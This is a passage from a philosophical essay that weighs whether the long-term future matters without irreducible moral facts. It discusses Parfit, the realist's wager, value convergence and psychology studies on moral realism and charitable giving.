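Viatopia's openness must also have limits. If it allows every moral view to flourish, the engineers of future B may be free to alter their descendants, who will later vote to remain servants. Nadia and Omar could agree to count only preferences people have formed freely, but they would then have to agree which influences leave a person free.

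## Does the future matter less without moral facts?

Working towards viatopia might take Nadia and Omar decades that they might rather spend on something else. A moral realist who makes that sacrifice can say that the future matters whatever anyone thinks of it. An antirealist can say only that it matters to her, or to people like her, and some philosophers think this gives her no real reason to make the sacrifice.

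### Parfit on nothing mattering

Derek Parfit made the best-known case for this in *On What Matters*. He thought something matters only if people have a reason to care about it. He also thought the important claims about what people have reason to do are irreducibly normative, meaning that nobody could restate them as claims about desires, happiness or anything else science describes. If no such claims were true, he argued, nothing would matter. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, he wrote that if everything real were part of the natural world, he and many other moral philosophers "would have wasted much of our lives".

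Parfit's standard rules out some realists as well as antirealists. A naturalist realist may think a future is better just because it contains more happiness. She believes in moral facts, but not irreducible ones, so Parfit would say that nothing matters on her view either.

R. M. Hare had a young Swiss guest who read a novel by Camus and announced that nothing mattered. Hare got him to agree that people who say something matters are expressing concern about it. Since the guest was obviously concerned about many things, Hare persuaded him that he had been mistaken. Parfit thought Hare had misunderstood him. The guest was worried that he had no reason to care about anything, and it doesn't help to tell him that he cares anyway. Mackie's followers can agree with Parfit about what the guest meant and still think there are no reasons of the kind he wanted.

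### Future agony

Parfit also argued that subjectivists are wrong about pain. He was criticizing the theory that all of a person's reasons depend on what she now wants, or would want if she knew the facts and thought carefully. Suppose Nadia knows that something will put her in agony next year. Even after careful thought, she doesn't want to avoid the agony, and it won't interfere with anything else she wants. The theory implies that she has no reason to avoid it. Parfit thought it obvious that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, so he concluded that the theory is false.

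Perhaps nobody has ever been like this, though Parfit's imaginary man with Future Tuesday Indifference comes close. Parfit didn't need a real example, because a theory of reasons should also give the right answer about people who could exist.

In "Parfit's Case against Subjectivism" (2011), David Sobel agrees that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, but thinks subjectivists can explain it. Part of being in agony is hating how one feels. When next year comes, Nadia will want the agony to stop, so even subjectivists can say she will then have a reason to stop it. They only have to add that if a person will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to help bring it about. Nadia's reasons would then come from her future attitudes as well as her present ones.

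Parfit could ask why Nadia should care now about attitudes she will have later. Sobel's reply seems good to me, because the idea that reasons come from a person's attitudes doesn't imply that only her present attitudes count. His principle gives weight to attitudes that don't exist yet, but only by covering a person's own later reasons, so it doesn't help the engineers of future B, who make their descendants love servitude. Nadia can accept it for her own pain and still refuse to let the servants' attitudes determine which future is better.

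For the same reason, the principle doesn't help with most of the suffering Nadia could prevent in the distant future, which would be other people's. Those people will have reasons to want it to stop, but on a subjectivist view this gives Nadia a reason to prevent it only if she cares about them. If she does, their suffering can matter to her as much as it matters to any realist. But a realist can say that their suffering also gives Caligula a reason to prevent it, while a subjectivist has to admit that it may not.

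### Caring without outside backing

The expressivist Simon Blackburn thinks that people who would stop caring if they lost their belief in moral facts have something wrong with their values. They have learned to think that things matter only if they matter to God, or forever, or apart from anyone's concerns. A father usually looks after his children without first checking whether they matter in any of these ways. Blackburn sees no reason to change our view of reality to suit people who have learned to think otherwise.

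Bernard Williams made a related point about the feeling that human life is absurd because it has no importance in the universe as a whole. He thought this feeling was a muddle, because if the universe has no point of view, nothing can be important or unimportant from its point of view.

Someone who used to believe in objective importance may not be confused if she is sorry to conclude that there is none. A woman who stops believing in an afterlife can be sad about it without making a mistake. Nadia could also be sorry that her work has no objective justification and still think it worth doing.

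Hazlett, in *The Epistemology of Desire and the Problem of Nihilism*, sees a harder problem for nihilists, who think that nothing matters. He argues that desire is a kind of evaluation and can therefore be irrational. If wanting Garden involves judging it to be good, then it seems irrational to want Garden while believing that nothing is good. Subjectivists and expressivists avoid this problem because they can say that Garden is good. An error theorist faces it, but she can ask what makes her desire irrational if there are no facts about what anyone ought to want. If Hazlett means only that her desire conflicts with her belief, she can admit the conflict and keep both.

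### Would moral facts settle what to do?

Parfit assumed that people who knew the irreducibly normative truths would know what to do. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that they might not. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that people know many moral truths that don't depend on anyone's mind. Clarke-Doane accepts this, and even thinks that this kind of realism is easy to establish, but he argues that it doesn't settle what to do.

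A community could guide its decisions with a word very like "ought" that refers to a different property, which Clarke-Doane calls ought-twin. There are truths about both properties. Suppose that people ought to aim for Garden but ought-twin to aim for Voyage, and that Nadia knows both truths. She still has to decide which to act on. She ought to be guided by what she ought to do, but it's equally true that she ought-twin to be guided by what she ought-twin to do.

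A realist might reply that "ought" marks a deeper division in reality than "ought-twin". Clarke-Doane answers with an example from the philosopher Matti Eklund. Suppose one community's word for "tasty" happens to pick out foods that contain a particular chemical element, while another community's word doesn't match any such chemical difference. The first community's word matches the divisions in nature better, but this doesn't give its members better taste in food.

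Another realist might deny that the property ought-twin exists, but Nadia could still ask whether to be guided by moral facts at all. Clarke-Doane quotes Blackburn: "For any fact, there is a question of what to do about it."

The realist's best reply is probably that to know what one ought to do, all things considered, is to have settled what to do, so anyone who still asks is confused or weak-willed. Clarke-Doane's answer depends on what "settled" means. If it describes a relation between knowledge and action, that relation has a twin too, and Nadia can ask which of them to go by. If it expresses a commitment, then Nadia has answered the question by committing herself, not by knowing the moral fact. A realist who finds the twin question unintelligible won't be persuaded, but she has to explain why her own question is privileged without using more words that have twins.

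The argument also applies to subjectivism and to any other view on which moral claims state facts. Nadia could know what her idealised self would prefer and still wonder whether to go along with it, as Carlsmith did when he imagined Galaxy Joe. Expressivists can avoid the problem if they think that concluding one ought to aim for Garden is already a way of deciding to aim for it. So if Clarke-Doane is right, realism doesn't give people the guidance that Parfit thought they would lose without it.

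Clarke-Doane also doubts that people need moral knowledge to make decisions. Someone who sees a drowning child needs to know that the child will die without help and that she can help. If she also has to check that helping would be good, she has what Williams called "one thought too many". This argument is less convincing for someone who promotes the good *de dicto*. Nadia knows she wants the drowning child to live, but she doesn't yet know what to want for the distant future.

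### The realist's wager

Some people doubt that there are irreducible moral facts but think they should act as if there were. They reason that if there are none, nothing matters, so they can ignore that possibility when they make decisions. Carlsmith calls this the realist's wager. It resembles Pascal's argument that people should bet on God even if they doubt that he exists.

Suppose Nadia thinks there is a 1% chance that moral facts exist. She thinks that if they do, spending her life steering the future would be worth 100, and living comfortably would be worth 10.

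| Choice | Moral facts (1%) | Nothing matters (99%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer the future | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Live comfortably | 10 | 0 | 0.1 |

Steering the future is the better choice however small the chance of moral facts is, as long as it isn't zero, because the possibility that nothing matters adds the same amount to the value of both choices. Jacob Ross defended reasoning of this kind in "Rejecting Ethical Deflationism" (2006). He thought that a person deciding what to do could set aside any theory on which all her options are equally good, because it gives her no reason to choose one over another.

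MacAskill objects to the zeros in "The Infectiousness of Nihilism" (2013). A nihilist doesn't give the options any value, not even zero, just as the number seven doesn't have a temperature of zero. Giving them all zero would mean that they are equally good. The entries in the column should therefore be "undefined". But 1% of 100 plus 99% of something undefined is also undefined, so Nadia can't compare her choices. A realist who is 99.9% confident has the same problem, since any chance of nihilism makes the whole calculation undefined. Nadia could leave the undefined entries out, but she would then be assuming that nihilism should have no influence on her decision, and the wager was supposed to show that.

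The wager has a simpler fault as an argument against antirealism in general, because its table leaves out most antirealists. Subjectivists, expressivists and constructivists can all say that some futures are better than others. The table needs another column for their views, with nonzero values.

### Wagers about belief

Near the end of the second volume of *On What Matters*, Parfit offered a wager about what to believe. *Can Pascal's Wager Save Morality from Ockham's Razor?* sets it out and defends it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

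1. If there are irreducibly normative truths, one of them is that we ought to believe in them.
2. If there are none, there is nothing we ought to believe, so it can't be true that we ought not to believe in them.
3. So we may have a reason to believe in them, and can't have a reason not to.
4. So we ought rationally to believe in them, though without claiming to be certain.

This looks circular, because the conclusion is about what we ought to believe and the question was whether there are any truths of that kind. The defence is that the argument only compares possibilities, which doesn't require assuming at the start that the actual world contains any normative truths. Error theorists often rely on Ockham's razor, the principle that we shouldn't believe in more kinds of things than we need to explain what we observe, and the paper also argues that they can't justify this principle without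 circularity.

The second step seems to me the weak one. It assumes there can be no normative truths unless some are irreducible. The paper argues for this, but a subjectivist will deny it, because she thinks people have reasons that come from their own aims. If Nadia wants to believe only what is true, and there are no irreducibly normative truths, then she has a reason not to believe in them, so believing in them is a bet she can lose.

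In *If Nothing Matters*, Kahane bases his wager on psychology. He expects people who came to believe in nihilism to lose their beliefs about what is good and bad, and then to care much less about those things. This loss wouldn't matter if nothing matters, but it would be a disaster if some things do. He concludes that people have practical reasons not to believe in nihilism or even try to find out whether it is true.

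*Can Pascal's Wager Save Morality from Ockham's Razor?* questions Kahane's prediction. If nihilism is true, people already live in a world where nothing matters, yet they care a great deal about justice and suffering. It isn't clear why learning that nihilism is true would make them stop. They might also keep believing that suffering is bad, and give up only the belief that it is bad independently of anyone's attitudes. Sharon Street, for instance, thinks that plenty of things matter, though none matter independently of anyone's attitudes. Kahane's wager may therefore be a reason to avoid complete nihilism, but not much of a reason to avoid subjectivism.

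### Martha's deal

Carlsmith tests the wager with a thought experiment. Martha, an angel who knows the truth about the foundations of ethics, offers Nadia a deal. If there are irreducible moral facts, Martha will give her $100. If there aren't, Martha will burn Nadia, her family and a hundred innocent children alive.

Suppose Nadia is 99% confident that nothing matters and 1% confident that there are irreducible moral facts. According to the wager, the burning counts for nothing, because it happens only if nothing matters. The deal is therefore worth 1% of $100, or $1, and she should accept it.

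Carlsmith thinks this is a terrible deal. One reason to refuse it is that things might matter even if there are no irreducible moral facts. If Nadia values preventing the burning at $1 billion, she should refuse as long as she thinks the chance of this is more than one in a billion.

Even if she rules it out completely, she may still not want anyone to burn. A nihilist thinks there are no facts about how anyone should feel, so she can't consistently think that people should be indifferent to everything.

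Carlsmith illustrates this with three tribes who build the same kind of temple. One tribe believes that a god called Galumph floats above its temples, and another believes that Galumph is the temples. The third has stopped believing in Galumph but still loves its temples. A sorcerer offers to add a few bricks to the believers' temples if he can burn all thousand of the unbelievers' temples. If the tribes judge the offer only by how well it protects Galumph, they will accept it. The unbelievers can fairly complain that this method ignores everything they care about. Carlsmith thinks people treat nihilists the same way when they judge a choice only by how much its results would matter.

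Carlsmith also describes a milder choice that shows how far someone accepts the wager. One button saves one life if there are irreducible moral facts, and a second saves *N* lives if there aren't. Suppose Nadia thinks there is a 10% chance that there are such facts, a 1% chance that there are none but things still matter, and an 89% chance that nihilism is true. If lives count for nothing under nihilism, the buttons are equally good when 10% × 1 = 1% × *N*, so her break-even *N* is 10. If the second button would save only nine lives, she should prefer a 10% chance of saving one person to a 90% chance of saving nine. If she also thinks that everything would matter ten times as much if there were irreducible facts, her break-even *N* rises to 100. Carlsmith's own break-even *N* is well below 1.

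A wagerer can answer that people would refuse any bargain like Martha's. Many wouldn't bet a hundred children's lives to win $100, even if the bet was that 2 + 2 is 4, so we can't infer much from their refusal about what they think of nihilism. This seems a fair reply to the deal about burning, but not to the choice between buttons, since neither button harms anyone.

She could also explain the wager differently. Perhaps she assumes that realism is true because she can't see how she could work out what matters if it were false, not because she thinks things would matter more if it were true. This version avoids the worst implications of the original, but it won't persuade antirealists who think they can work out what matters by reflecting on their own values.

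There is also no neutral way to show that more is at stake if realism is true. A Parfitian realist thinks reasons that come only from a person's desires have no weight, while a subjectivist thinks losing what one most cares about can be as bad as anything gets. Someone who uses the realist's standard to compare the two views has already sided with realism. The wager might still work for a person whose deepest aim is to follow irreducible moral facts, whatever they are. But most people who want to do the most good would probably give up that aim if those facts turned out to require collecting pebbles.

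The wager can make a practical difference because views about what is good may depend on views about moral facts. Nadia might think that creating more happy people is very important if there are irreducible moral facts, and much less important if there aren't. If she ignores the second possibility, she will aim for a much larger population than she otherwise would. Carlsmith mentions that Eliezer Yudkowsky once accepted the wager and concluded that people should bring about the singularity, a runaway advance in machine intelligence, as fast as possible. Yudkowsky later decided this was extremely misguided. Carlsmith thinks that reaching a wise future, in which people can understand these questions much better, is a reasonable goal whichever view is right.

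### Betting that values will converge

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a related argument that doesn't require anyone to think that nothing matters without moral facts. In Forethought's essay on convergence, they compare three hypotheses about what would happen under good conditions:

- No convergence: beings with different preferences hardly ever arrive at the same values.
- Human convergence: humans generally arrive at the same values as one another, but aliens and AIs don't.
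- Broad convergence: a fairly large share of humans, aliens and AIs all arrive at the same values.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think human convergence is less likely than either no convergence or broad convergence. If there is no convergence, Nadia may seem to do best by seeking power, since nobody else will want what she wants. If there is broad convergence, she could do more good by helping humanity survive or by improving the future in ways that others will also come to value. They think she should act much more on the assumption of broad convergence.

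Their example for no convergence is the power-seeker who raises the future from a hundred-millionth to a millionth of the value it would have if she controlled everything. For broad convergence, they suppose that humanity has an 80% chance of survival and that a surviving future would have 10% of its possible value. Raising the chance of survival by 1 in 100,000 then adds a millionth of the possible value in expectation (10% of 1/100,000). Improving the surviving future by a millionth of the possible value adds slightly less (80% of 1/1,000,000).

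These figures fill most of a table. I assume that seeking power adds almost nothing under broad convergence, because others would use the power in much the same way.

| What Nadia does | Gain if no convergence | Gain if broad convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Becomes 100 times more powerful | 0.99 millionths | About 0 |
| Raises the chance of survival by 1 in 100,000 | 0.0000001 millionths | 1 millionth |
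| Improves the surviving future by 1 millionth | Not given | 0.8 millionths |

The best entries in the two columns are almost equal. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think someone who devotes her life to survival or to improving the future can achieve more than these small changes. If so, she can do more under broad convergence than a power-seeker can without it.

The comparison is uncertain because the two columns measure fractions of different things. Without convergence, the whole is the value of a future that Nadia controls completely, judged by her own values. With broad convergence, it is the value of the best future, judged by values that many others share. The main argument has no common scale for the two. Let *k* be the first whole divided by the second, and suppose Nadia could raise the chance of survival by one in 10,000. That would add 10 millionths of the whole under broad convergence.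 If she thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely, seeking power is better only if *k* is above about 10. If she thinks no convergence is nine times as likely as broad convergence, *k* only has to be above about 1.1.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give another reason, which they call much more debatable, for focusing on broad convergence. MacAskill expects that after reflection he would be much more likely to have strong preferences about the whole cosmos if values converge broadly, and to stay closer to common sense if they don't. He would then have less at stake without convergence, so his *k* is small. But this is a prediction about MacAskill's own values, and it doesn't apply to Omar if he would want as much happiness as possible whether or not anyone agreed with him.

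An antirealist can set *k* with a choice like Martha's buttons. Suppose one button adds a millionth of the possible value if there is broad convergence, and another adds a millionth if there is none. If Nadia thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely and doesn't mind which button she presses, her *k* is 1. Even then, broad convergence deserves more of her attention if she can achieve more under it. The argument then depends on how much one person can change, not on the idea that a future without convergence hardly matters.

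### Does belief in moral facts change behaviour?

Kahane's prediction that people would care less if they gave up their beliefs about value is partly a matter for psychologists. The best-known experiments on belief in moral facts are in Young and Durwin's *Moral realism as moral motivation* (2012). Durwin stood near subway stations in greater Boston and asked 138 passers-by to donate to a charity for impoverished children. Before the appeal, he asked 46 of them whether they agreed that some things are just morally right or wrong, wherever in the world a person comes from. He asked another 45 whether they agreed that culture and upbringing shape our values, so that no moral question has an absolute right answer. The other 47 heard the appeal without either question.

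People who heard the realist question were about twice as likely to donate as people in either other group. Those who heard the antirealist question donated about as often as those who heard neither. Durwin knew the hypothesis and may have influenced people without meaning to, but Young and Durwin report that canvassers who didn't know it found the same basic pattern.

They then asked 200 people online how much of $20 they would give to a charity of their choice, and analysed the answers of 191. The realist question was the same as before. The antirealist question now ended with the idea that people have to discover their own moral truths, because the earlier wording might have given people an excuse not to donate. On average, people said they would give $9.86 after the realist question, $7.32 after the antirealist question and $6.17 after a question about online studies. The gap between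 the first two amounts is about a third of a standard deviation. About 80% of the realist group said they would give something, compared with 90% of each of the other groups, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But more people in the realist group said they would give the full $20.

Neither experiment compared realists with antirealists, because nearly everyone said yes to whichever question they heard. Only one person on the street and five online disagreed. The realist question also doesn't mention facts that are independent of what anyone thinks or wants, so a constructivist who thinks that every agent's standpoint leads to the same moral truths could agree with it. Young and Durwin suggest that the question might have worked by making people feel connected to the children through a shared morality. An antirealist can feel that connection too. The results also don't suggest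 that antirealism makes people less generous, since the antirealist groups gave about as much as the control groups.

Neither experiment seems to have been independently replicated, and similar studies have a poor record. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, reviewed 70 close replications of studies in which a small cue was supposed to change people's behaviour. In 94% of them the effect was smaller than in the original, and only 17% found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Young and Durwin cite an earlier finding that people cheat less after recalling the Ten Commandments. When other researchers later tested this in 25 laboratories, the reminder didn't reduce cheating. I therefore put little weight on the finding that a single question doubled donations.

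*Exposure to moral relativism compromises moral behavior* reports a result that looks worse for antirealists. People who read a relativist argument for tolerating female genital mutilation were more likely to cheat in a raffle than people who read an absolutist argument against it, or people in a control group. In another experiment, people who read an absolutist definition of morality were less willing to commit petty theft than people who read a relativist one. But relativism isn't the same as antirealism. The first experiment also varied whether people read a defence or a condemnation of a practice that many find horrifying, so the difference in cheating may have had little to do with theories of morality.

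It is also unclear what people mean when they call a moral claim objective. According to *Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, 2025), most people treat some moral questions as having objective answers and others as depending on one's perspective. Moss and colleagues suggest that people do this partly to show how much disagreement they will tolerate. In their studies, participants thought that relativists were more tolerant and empathic and had better characters, while objectivists seemed more serious about morality. The explanation is uncertain, because participants didn't change their answers when told that someone who agreed or disagreed with them would evaluate them. If it is right, though, some people who call a moral claim objective are showing how firmly they hold it, and psychologists could mistake the effects of firm commitment for the effects of believing in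 moral facts.

Even a large and reliable effect wouldn't show that there are moral facts. People might give more to charity because they believed a god was watching, whether or not one existed. Nor would the effect show that realists are better at steering the future. Young and Durwin deliberately chose a cause that nearly everyone thinks is good, and they warn that the results might differ for a controversial one. They also mention researchers who think that belief in moral facts motivates suicide bombers. The choice between Garden and Voyage is controversial, so becoming more convinced that there are moral facts might just make Nadia and Omar work harder against each other.
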